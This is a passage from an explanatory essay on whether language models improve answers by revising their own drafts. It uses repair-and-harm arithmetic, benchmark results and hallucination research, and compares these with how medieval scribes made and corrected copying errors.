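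More forceful instructions to revise seem to make the results worse. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) held constant 11 models' first answers to BoolQ questions and tested five instructions for revising them. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and the more forceful ones added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

### Why accurate models have more to lose

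Let p be the accuracy before revision, r the repair rate and h the harm rate. Revision gains (1 − p)r in accuracy and loses ph, so it helps only if

> r > h × p ÷ (1 − p)

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the multiplier p ÷ (1 − p) rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that repaired all its errors would still lose accuracy if it spoiled more than about 5% of its right answers. To break even on BoolQ, GPT-4o would have needed a repair rate of about 60%, twice its actual rate.

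Two results from Tianzhu Zhang show how much the effect of a second pass depends on a model's initial accuracy. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, it repaired 122 and spoiled 159, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. On school mathematics, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B repaired the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its answers were right at the start.

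That starting score is oddly low, given that GPT-3.5 reached 75.9% on the same kind of problem in 2023. Tianzhu Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the repairs may only have made an answer readable. Across the study's 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that seem doubtful. Tianzhu Zhang trained small programs to choose which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for a Qwen coding model on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly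 because the saved records aren't enough to confirm that every program was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

The same arithmetic shows how little we can learn from some older results. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics questions correctly at first, and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich calculates that the revision must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, but could have repaired anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong ones.

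### Tasks on which a second pass helps

Stav and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that self-correction does not always fail. They tested fairly recent models with a single round of revision and no answer key. Their six benchmarks were logic formulas, a broad set of reasoning tasks called BBEH, expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. They reported BBEH's open and multiple-choice questions separately. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent.

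| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple choice | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
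| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

To solve a logic formula, the model has to set each variable to true or false so that many short conditions all hold, which is much harder than checking a proposed setting. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model spoiled a right answer on more than 2.1% of all the formulas. The gains on the expert questions were smaller, and were statistically significant only for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite.

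In the word games, a move can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. With a second pass, DeepSeek's score at Hangman rose from 42.5 to 51.7. Claude Haiku got worse at Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, apparently whether or not the first clue was good.

Stav and colleagues used BBEH's 23 kinds of task to test whether the gain is larger when answers are easier to check. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, scored each task for how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning the task needs. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no correlation. The correlation with ease of checking was statistically clear for three of the five individual models.

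Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 10.1 on object counting. They fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on film recommendations, both of which were rated low for ease of checking. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just 23 tasks and the judges were language models, but it fits the result on logic formulas.

One weakness is that only the revision prompt for the formulas told the model to check every condition one by one. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the first answers may not have been the best the model could give. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with using the same amount of computation for fresh attempts. Even so, their models found and repaired many errors without outside help, so it is useful to ask which errors a model can find this way.

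### Where repeated revision would settle

The repair and harm rates also give a simple prediction for further rounds. After one revision, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

> next accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

If the rates stay the same, accuracy stops changing when losses equal gains, that is, when ph = (1 − p)r. Solving for p gives

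> limit = r ÷ (r + h)

The starting accuracy has dropped out. In each round, the distance to the limit shrinks to (1 − r − h) times what it was. DeepSeek V3.1's results from Stav and colleagues, converted from percentages to counts, show how far apart two limits can be for one model:

| What happened to the answer | Logic formulas | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right and stayed right | 183 | 10 |
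| Right and became wrong | 1 | 17 |
| Wrong and became right | 34 | 30 |
| Wrong and stayed wrong | 16 | 143 |

The second pass repaired 34 of 50 wrong answers (r = 68%) and spoiled 1 of 184 right ones (h = about 0.5%). If those rates held on every pass, accuracy would rise from 78.6% to 92.7% after one pass, 97.2% after two and 98.6% after three, approaching a limit of 0.68 ÷ 0.685, or about 99%.

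On the expert questions, r is 30 out of 173, or about 17%, and h is 17 out of 27, or about 63%. With repeated revision at these rates, accuracy would rise from 13.5% to 20.0%, then 21.3%, and level off at about 22%. If the same rates held for any set of answers to such questions, even a perfect set would fall to about 22%. But h is based on only 27 answers, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 78%.

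It is also doubtful whether those 30 repairs reflect any skill. If a model drops right and wrong answers equally often and picks another of the m options at random, its repair rate is h ÷ (m − 1) and its limit is 1 ÷ m, however often it switches. With five options, the limit would be 20%, and a harm rate of 63% would come with a repair rate of about 16%. DeepSeek's limit of 22% and repair rate of 17% are barely higher. With ten options, random switching would repair only 7%, and DeepSeek's 17% would be well above chance.

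DeepSeek's first answers scored 13.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions, so switching answers at random could alone have raised the score. Luck can't explain the results on the logic formulas in the same way, because a random setting of the variables rarely satisfies every condition.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence in different notation. Their "confidence level" is the share of right answers that a model keeps, or 1 − h, and their "critique score" is the repair rate. They estimated both from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of eight models on eight tests. When they changed the starting accuracy, the model still ended up at the same level. They also confirmed that accuracy climbs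 towards 100% when an answer key protects every right answer, since h is then zero.

The prediction depends on the rates staying constant, and there are good reasons why they might not. Suppose a model repairs half of its wrong answers in the first round, can never repair the other half, and spoils no right answers. Its first-round repair rate of 50% gives a predicted accuracy limit of 100%, but its repair rate drops to zero in the second round and the remaining errors are never fixed.

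The rates can't have stayed constant in the ten-round conversations that Zhang and colleagues held with GPT-3.5. If the first-round rates of 52% and 34% had held, the model would have changed each answer about four times on average, but it changed 81% of its answers more than six times. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer in each round, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept asking within one conversation, and the repeated doubt may have made the model increasingly likely to switch.

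The rates also depend on the questions and on what else the model is given. Reitich found that rates measured on one mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems could give wrong predictions for another. In a programming test, giving the reviser material from a second model raised the number of spoiled programs from 28 to 100 out of 357. DeepSeek's limits of 99% and 22% are extrapolated from a single round, and other questions or prompts would change them.

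### Whether stronger models make more stubborn errors

If a better model makes fewer mistakes, the ones it still makes might be the hardest to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports this pattern as an "accuracy-correction paradox". Three models solved 500 of the more complex problems from a test of school mathematics, and each then revised its own wrong solutions:

| Model | First accuracy | Errors repaired | Repair rate, with 95% interval |
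|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 17% (6–35%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 27% (20–34%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29% (22–37%) |

The intervals overlap, so the difference in a single round could be chance. The gap was much wider over three rounds, with DeepSeek-Chat repairing 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. But these figures are each model's best rate in any round, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which round that was.

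Li's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, which more often came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. These labels may be unreliable, because the models classified their own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku had recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions when asked. Li also concludes that telling a model where its error is hurts all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat made 8 repairs with such a hint and 5 without it.

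A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the pattern. Each model revised only the problems it had failed, and the ones DeepSeek-Chat failed were probably harder. Any mistakes in the answer key, which revision can't repair, would also make up a larger share of its 30 supposed errors. A fair comparison would use problems that all the models had failed.

The five newer models in the study by Stav and colleagues don't follow a clear pattern either. Gemini Pro, the most accurate, had the lowest repair rate on BBEH's open questions, at about 9%. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions it had the second highest, at 25%, and it repaired all seven of its errors on the logic formulas. Its low harm rate stands out more. On the expert questions it spoiled 27% of its right answers, while the others spoiled 52% to 77%. The models may therefore differ more in how often they keep right answers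 than in how often they repair wrong ones.

### Questions of fact

Most of this evidence concerns puzzles and mathematics, where a model can redo a calculation. A model can't calculate a fact such as a birthplace, so on a second pass it can only try to recall it again.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The models answered each question once in their own words and once by choosing from a list, then revised their answers up to five times. When they answered in their own words, they often changed their answers. Many early changes replaced a misconception with the truth, but in later rounds the models increasingly replaced true answers with false ones. Accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds. When they chose from a list, they rarely gave up a right answer or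 corrected a wrong one.

Rahmani and colleagues' multiple-choice result is almost the opposite of GPT-3.5's steep drop in accuracy on everyday knowledge, which was also tested with multiple-choice questions. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Their prompt asked the models only to review their previous responses, without telling them to find problems. Misconceptions are also unusually easy to correct, because the training texts of a model that repeats one often include the correction too.

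The effect also depends on the method of revision. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests and averaged the results over a range of models. The four methods that used no outside help changed accuracy by −11.2 to +4.7 points on questions that combine facts from several articles, and by −16.1 to +1.1 points on questions about everyday knowledge. Self-Refine was the best of the four on both tests. The worst was a version of Reflexion without the outside tools it was designed to use.

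Two of the methods gained about 20 points on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. But the average first score there was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the first answers were probably unreadable or the product of a poor prompt, so the gain is weak evidence that the models corrected their science. DeepSeek-V3, whose first answers were already strong, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most of the tests.

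The break-even condition is probably the most useful result for someone revising a text. If 3.7% of claims are false, the rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking without search, a revision has to repair false claims at about 26 times the rate at which it spoils true ones to keep the share of true claims the same. A reviser that leaves most claims alone can keep the rate of spoiling that low, but it will also miss most of the false claims unless it has some way to identify them.

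## Which copying errors did scribes correct, and which did they pass on?

Unlike a model revising from memory, a scribe copying a book by hand could check his text against the exemplar, the manuscript he was copying. Many errors still passed into later copies.

Textual criticism tries to undo that damage. No classical author's own manuscript survives, so editors of Greek and Latin texts have only copies, each an unknown number of steps from the original. In *Scribes and Scholars*, Reynolds and Wilson describe how editors first compare the copies to recover the earliest text behind them, then decide whether that text is what the author wrote, and try to repair it if it isn't. Editors aim to recover the author's words, including any false statements the author made.

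### How copies went wrong

Scribes sometimes confused letters that looked alike. The Roman poet Lucretius calls atoms seeds, and in one line about them a scribe wrote *femina* ("woman") for *semina* ("seeds"). Many manuscripts also ran words together without spaces. In Petronius's first-century novel, a character says that a rich man "grew from a penny", *ab asse crevit*. A copyist divided the letters differently and wrote *abbas secrevit*, although *abbas* means "abbot" and there were no abbots until centuries after Petronius.

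A scribe also had to keep finding his place in the manuscript he was copying. If the same word occurred twice within a few lines, he could copy as far as the first occurrence, look back, and carry on from the second, leaving out everything in between. This happened to the scribe of the Freer Gospels, an early Greek manuscript from Egypt. One verse in Luke says that of two people in a bed, one will be taken and the other left, and the next verse says the same of two women grinding grain. Both verses end with the same Greek verb, and the scribe skipped the second verse. James Royse, who studied the manuscript's corrections for *The Freer Biblical Manuscripts*, found that the scribe noticed after about three more words, marked those for deletion and went back. A few other scribes left the same verse out.

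A scribe who lost his place could also leave out a needed repetition of letters or add one that didn't belong. The Freer scribe broke the Greek word *autois* ("to them") across two lines and wrote its first syllable on both.

Other errors came from the scribe's memory. The Gospels tell many of the same stories in slightly different words, and a scribe who knew them all could slip from one version into another. In Luke, the crowd at the trial of Jesus shouts "Crucify, crucify him!" The Freer scribe began to write this, then introduced an error by erasing the second "crucify", which brought Luke into line with Mark. *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (Head, 2004) summarises work by Ernest Colwell, which found that scribes changed a phrase to match the text around it far more often than to match a distant parallel.

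Scribes also sometimes replaced unfamiliar words with familiar ones, which textual critics call trivialisation. In the manuscripts of Lucretius, something strays *longius* ("farther") from death, an ordinary Latin adverb. An ancient grammarian quotes the same line specifically to illustrate a much rarer form, *longiter*, so most editors print that instead. Nobody reading the manuscripts alone would have suspected an error, because the line with *longius* is good Latin.

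Notes in the margin or between the lines also caused errors. In Matthew 12, Jesus rebukes those he has healed in some manuscripts and warns them in others. In the Freer Gospels, he does both. Royse concludes that an earlier manuscript had one version in the text and the other beside it as an alternative, and that a scribe mistook the alternative for an addition.

Some scribes also improved the text on purpose. P45, an early papyrus copy of the Gospels and Acts, has a shorter text than every other manuscript in at least fifty places, and the shortened sentences still read well. Colwell took this as deliberate editing. But intentions are hard to prove, and Racine, in another chapter of *The Freer Biblical Manuscripts*, warns against seeing a plan behind every change. A scribe whose mind wandered could produce some of the same results.

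### Errors that leave nonsense and errors that leave good sense

How an error arose matters less to a later reader than the text it produced. Two of these errors could be corrected without a better copy. *Femina* doesn't fit the grammar of Lucretius's sentence, and a corrector of one manuscript changed it to *semina*. The abbot makes no sense in Petronius, and a later scholar removed him by dividing the words differently.

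Greek and Latin scribes wrote numbers with letters, so a copying slip could turn one number into another. In one of Cicero's letters, the manuscripts disagree about the price that the consul Messalla paid for a house. One gives 13,400,000 sesterces, which Reynolds and Wilson consider astronomical. They find 3,300,000 plausible, but say that nobody can be certain. The sentence reads equally well with either figure, and only a reader who knows something about Roman house prices would have reason to doubt the higher one. The wrong birthplace in the Marwede biography is the same kind of error, because "born in Graz" reads as well as "born in Linz".

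An omission can be just as hard to see. The passage in Luke has no visible gap when the women grinding grain are left out. The scribe could find the omission by checking the manuscript he copied from, but someone who owned only his copy could not.

Scribes differed in how often their errors left nonsense. Colwell counted the singular readings in three early papyri, P45, P66 and P75. These readings appear in no other manuscript, so they are likely to be the scribe's own mistakes. *The oldest MSS are not the best* (Pickering, 2022) quotes the counts, which exclude common spelling variations, to argue that the earliest manuscripts are the worst. Most editors of the New Testament reject that view, but the counts themselves come from Colwell.

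| Papyrus | Singular readings | Share that are nonsense | How the scribe copied, according to Colwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| P66 | 482 | 40% | Syllable by syllable |
| P75 | 257 | 25% | Letter by letter |
| P45 | 275 | 10% | By phrases and clauses |

The scribe of P45 seems to have read a whole phrase, understood it and then written it out. When he got it wrong, he usually wrote a different phrase that also made sense. P45 has about as many singular readings as P75, but a later reader would have noticed far fewer of them. A language model also tends to produce wording that fits its context, so its mistakes are more likely to resemble those of P45 than P66.

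Singular readings, which appear in only one manuscript, are an imperfect guide to what a scribe did, since he may have copied some of them faithfully from a lost exemplar. Federico Marchetti tested the method of studying scribes through these readings on manuscripts of Dante whose exemplars survive. He found that it attributes false data to the copyist, according to Evangelical Textual Criticism's *Colwell, Direct Copies, and Singular Readings in Dante* (2019).

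### How often scribes corrected each kind of error

The blog Evangelical Textual Criticism (2016) states the usual assumption that scribes were less likely to copy nonsense than sense. If so, errors that made sense should have survived longer, because scribes would not have noticed them.

P66, a papyrus also called P.Bodmer II, shows how much one scribe could correct. Nongbri (2018), in *The Corrections in P.Bodmer II*, reports 465 corrections on its 150 or so surviving pages and, following Royse, attributes all but one to the scribe himself. The scribe apparently checked his work twice, first against his exemplar, to fix his blunders, and then against a second manuscript, when he changed more than 100 passages to a different reading. At John 7:41, for instance, he replaced one normal Greek way of introducing a speaker with another. Both made sense, so he could hardly have made that change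 without a second copy.

The published counts for P45, P66 and P75 don't seem to show whether the scribes corrected nonsense at a higher rate than sensible errors, but a larger study allows the comparison. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, sorted 2,279 singular readings from eleven chapters of the New Testament by their effect on the text and counted how many of each type a scribe or later corrector had put right. Dividing the number corrected by the total for each type gives the share corrected.

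| Effect of the error | Readings | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 558 | 145 | 26% |
| Sense harder to follow | 244 | 42 | 17% |
| Rougher style | 606 | 100 | 17% |
| No noticeable effect | 676 | 41 | 6% |
| Smoother style | 188 | 18 | 10% |
| Sense easier to follow | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Correctors fixed 26% of the errors that produced nonsense, but only about 12% of all the errors that left some sense, and 6% of those that made no noticeable difference. The gap may have been wider, because some of the modern editions that Wilson relied on rarely report nonsense, especially if someone later corrected it. On these figures, though, about three quarters of the nonsense stayed in the manuscripts.

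The Freer scribe left the doubled syllable uncorrected, though he corrected the same kind of slip at the end of a line in two other places. Correctors also seem to have got tired. In P46, an early papyrus of Paul's letters, they fixed fewer than one in ten of the scribe's errors, according to a study by Günther Zuntz that Pickering quotes. The share fell towards the end of the book, and whole pages had no corrections.

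Most of these correctors had an exemplar to check the copy against. In the Freer Gospels, Royse counts 85 corrections by the scribe and 69 by a second person, and he thinks virtually all of the second person's changes restored the exemplar's wording. A corrector who compared every word with the exemplar should have found a wrong word that made sense as easily as one that didn't. Correctors still caught more of the nonsense, which suggests that they didn't compare every word and that they looked more closely where the copy read badly. A corrector with no exemplar would presumably have found even fewer of the sensible errors.

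One correction in the Freer Gospels closely resembles what a self-revision loop does. In Matthew 15, Jesus says that what comes out of the mouth comes from the heart and makes a person unclean, because evil thoughts come out of the heart. The scribe skipped from the verb in "comes from the heart", which is singular in Greek, to the "come" that goes with "evil thoughts", leaving a singular verb with a plural subject. The second corrector made the verb plural, which fixed the grammar but did not restore the missing words about becoming unclean. Royse thinks the corrector had lost his own place between the exemplar and the copy. Similarly, the revision of the Marwede biography removed the statement that she retired after her death but left her birthplace as Graz.

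### Why editors prefer the harder reading, and when they shouldn't

If two copies differ and both make sense, an editor can ask which reading a scribe would more easily have changed into the other. Scribes tended to replace rare or old-fashioned words and to simplify thoughts they couldn't follow, so the harder reading is more likely to be the original. Editors call this principle *difficilior lectio potior*, "the harder reading is the stronger". It gives them a reason to prefer *longiter* to *longius* even without the grammarian's evidence.

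Racine observes that teachers tend to enjoy smooth, clear student papers, but an editor following this principle will often choose the rougher version of a text. He compared Matthew 8 in the Freer Gospels with the same chapter in Codex Vaticanus, another early manuscript. The Freer text repeats names and nouns more often, so it holds together slightly better. He concludes that this difference doesn't help to decide which text is older, because someone reworking a passage can either improve its flow or disturb it.

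Reynolds and Wilson accept the principle but think editors have overused it, particularly to defend odd grammar, since a reading may be difficult simply because it is wrong.

Wilson argues that scribes hardly ever made a text easier to understand. Only 8 of his 2,279 singular readings did so, while 244 made the sense harder without reducing it to nonsense. By Wilson's count, Colwell mentioned 5 such improvements among 1,014 singular readings, and Royse 9 among 1,125. Scribes also made the style rougher more often than smoother, in 606 readings compared with 188. The main reason is that scribes often left words out. Royse had already found in *Scribal habits in early Greek New Testament papyri* that the scribes of the six most extensive early papyri tended to omit more than they added.

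These figures are a serious problem for anyone who applies the rule mechanically, but singular readings may not be the best place to look for successful trivialisations. An easier wording that later scribes copied would now be in many manuscripts, so it would no longer count as singular. Wilson anticipated a version of this objection and checked 750 "sub-singular" readings, which have slightly more support, and found that only 4 improved the sense. That partly answers the objection, but this count would also miss readings that spread widely. The rule still seems reasonable where one reading is rare but correct and the other is commonplace, as with *longiter*, but it is much weaker as a claim about what scribes usually did.

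Wilson also found that scribes usually made a text rougher. A language model asked to improve a draft usually makes it smoother, so it is more like the correctors, who removed 100 of the rougher readings and only 18 of the smoother ones. A manuscript therefore generally read better after correction. Wilson can't tell whether the correctors cared about style or were just putting back missing words. A corrector who restored a word from the exemplar improved both style and accuracy, but a model that adds a word because the sentence sounds better with it may improve only the style.

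### Language models as copyists and editors

Language models mostly don't make the visual errors that scribes made, because a model that receives its draft as digital text doesn't have to decipher handwriting or look back and forth between two pages. It can still leave passages out, but usually for other reasons, such as a limit on the length of its answer.

Errors that came from a scribe's memory and sense of language are much closer to a model's. Wilson describes scribes on "auto-pilot", whose minds drifted to a neighbouring phrase or a parallel story. A model favours probable wording, so it can likewise replace an unusual detail with a more common one, make two passages agree when they should differ, or add something that fits, whether or not it is true.

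*Constraint Poisoning and Parametric Memory Override* (2026) describes several such errors in a model that was editing a text about historical texts. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro edit an 8,000-word paper on the sources of nineteenth-century homeopathic handbooks. They told it to keep to the evidence in the paper, and recorded ten ways in which it went wrong. Several of them match the older classes of error:

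| What the model did | Similar copying error |
|---|---|
| Expanded the date "c. 1881" to the full publication span, 1879–1891, from its training | A reader's note drawn into the text |
| Corrected one interval to 51 years, then also changed a doctor's "fifty years of clinical practice" to 51 | Assimilation to a nearby passage |
| Put two kinds of historical source, which the paper kept apart, into one category | Trivialisation |
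| Replaced the paper's central term, "Editorial Convergence", with "textual transmission" | Trivialisation, or a mistaken improvement |

The expanded date was correct, but adding it was still an editing error, because the model put its own knowledge into a text whose authors had chosen to give only an approximate date. The change to the doctor's career was worse, because the model made a round number, "fifty years", more precise without any evidence.

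The model also invented a date. When told to correct a claim that sixty years separated works of 1830 and about 1881, it calculated in its comments an interval of 54 years, using the year 1884, which appeared nowhere in the paper. The subtraction was right, so a reader who checked only that would have found nothing wrong.

This is thin evidence for how models edit in general. The researchers used a model from 2024 to edit one paper of their own. They developed their instructions by trial and error and describe the failures without counting how often each occurred. They report that stricter instructions stopped several of the failures. For example, the model kept the approximate date once they forbade the longer one and demanded the exact characters "c. 1881". The study shows that a model can make these errors despite instructions, but a current model might make far fewer.

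In all of these cases there was an original to return to. The researchers could compare their paper with the model's version and see that "c. 1881" had changed, just as a scribe could check his copy against the exemplar. When the exemplar is lost, editors can sometimes recover its wording from other copies, or propose a conjecture, a reading supported by reasoning alone. Anyone using these methods assumes that a correct reading once existed.

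That assumption often fails for a model's first draft. The wrong birthplace in the Marwede biography has something like an original, since some of the training texts gave "Linz". The model can't open those texts again, but someone else could find one and compare. The invented book, *A Moss Flora of the Eastern Alps*, has no original because its title isn't a garbled version of a real one. Even a complete collection of writing about Marwede would contain no true wording to restore.

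The closest equivalent in a manuscript is an interpolation, a passage that somebody other than the author added later. An editor may be able to expose one by finding an older copy without it. The biography has no earlier version without the book, because the book was in the first draft. An editor could only search for the book, fail to find it and remove the sentence.

When the model then revises the biography, it does have an exemplar, its own draft. A good scribe would copy both Graz and the book from that draft without a mistake.

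## Does the model know that its claim is false?

In an intrinsic loop, a model can check a claim such as "born in Graz" only against its own weights, which also produced the draft. The simplest explanation for surviving errors is therefore that the weights don't contain the correct fact, so the model can't detect the mistake when it reviews the draft.

That explanation is right for only some errors. One way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it differently, for example in a new conversation that doesn't contain the draft. Models often pass this test on facts they have just got wrong.

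### Why rarely mentioned facts lead to confident errors

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech calculated how much a model can be expected not to know. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other information, so a model has either seen it in training or has to guess. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of birthdays the model saw exactly once to estimate how many it never saw. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. In more text of the same kind, about 20% of the birthday statements would concern people whose birthday the model had never seen.

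A base model is one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training in how to answer people. It imitates texts that usually state a birthday and rarely admit to not knowing one. For a birthday it never saw, it therefore tends to produce a date, which is almost certain to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

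Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training statements, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces statements it gives a high probability and how often those statements occur in the training text.

If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are each the only mention of a person's birthday, s is 0.20 and m is 364. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so with δ at zero the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same s, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, because the proof's allowance for chance variation is larger.

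A model can avoid this limit by declining to answer, which makes δ large. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors inevitable only for base models.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so it doesn't explain why a model repeats a misconception found on thousands of web pages. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, a "fact" is anything that the source documents can contain, whether or not it is true.

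### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for declining.

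They propose that each question state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is then

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

An answer's average score is above zero only when p, the probability that it is right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, so an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores −3 on average.

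Even a small penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two small models on SimpleQA. One model declined about half the questions, and the other answered nearly all of them. Without a penalty, the model that answered more scores 24 points per hundred questions and the more cautious one scores 22. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, their scores are −51 and −4.

These incentives apply to short questions, and whether they affect revision is less certain. But a model that has learned to give a specific answer rather than none would probably also keep "born in Graz" rather than write that the birthplace is unknown.

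### False claims that models reject when asked separately

Ignorance can't explain errors that the model itself can identify. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. One set was about whether a number was prime, another was about whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the third was about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university. The right answer to every senator question was no.

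Both models started more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. If that first word was wrong, they went on to support it with a false claim. When GPT-4 was asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it said yes and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it said that Hale had attended Bowdoin College. The researchers call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to further mistakes it would not otherwise make.

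They put each false claim back to the model that had made it, in a separate conversation:

| Questions | ChatGPT: false claims rejected | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

The paper reports 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator set, but the counts work out to 64%. Using that figure lowers ChatGPT's average over the three sets from the published 67% to 66%. GPT-4's average was 87%.

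Only the senator questions concern facts about the world, and on those GPT-4 rejected about three quarters of its own false claims. This figure may overstate its knowledge because every check contained a false claim, so a model that generally tended to answer no would also have done well.

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, both models answered all 500 senator questions correctly. Many current models reason before they answer, so they should make this mistake less often. A self-revision loop can still recreate the conditions for it, because the critic reads the false claim together with everything the draft says to support it. In the Marwede biography, for example, the remark about four editions makes the invented book look more real.

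### Asking who wrote an invented book

Separate questions can also expose invented references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models to list existing references on 200 computer science topics and collected 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. By that test, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

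The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated, without letting it search. They asked directly whether each reference existed, repeating the question ten times. They also asked for the authors in three separate conversations and had the model compare the three lists of names. A model should name much the same authors each time if a real paper appeared often enough in its training data, but its guesses for an invented paper tend to differ.

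Both methods worked well for GPT-4. In a random pair of one real and one invented title, the real one scored higher about 89% of the time with the best direct question and 88% with the question about authors, compared with 50% by chance. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly.

Asking about authors does not expose an invented title if the title suggests one obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three conversations named the same two authors, who had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Marwede's moss flora could pass the test in the same way if she were its obvious author.

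The opposite mistake happens with real but obscure books when the model can produce the title but not the authors. The test therefore measures how much the model can recall about a book rather than whether the book exists.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To correct an error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate it and supply a correction. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested locating and correcting separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of swapped objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution for four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did so for the fifth. GPT-4 was the best of five models at locating mistakes, but it gave the right location,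 or correctly reported that there was no mistake, for only 53% of the solutions.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The model wrote up to eight new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong solutions, depending on the task. When the model redid a randomly chosen step instead, it corrected between 5% and 22%. Much of the improvement therefore came from knowing where the mistake was.

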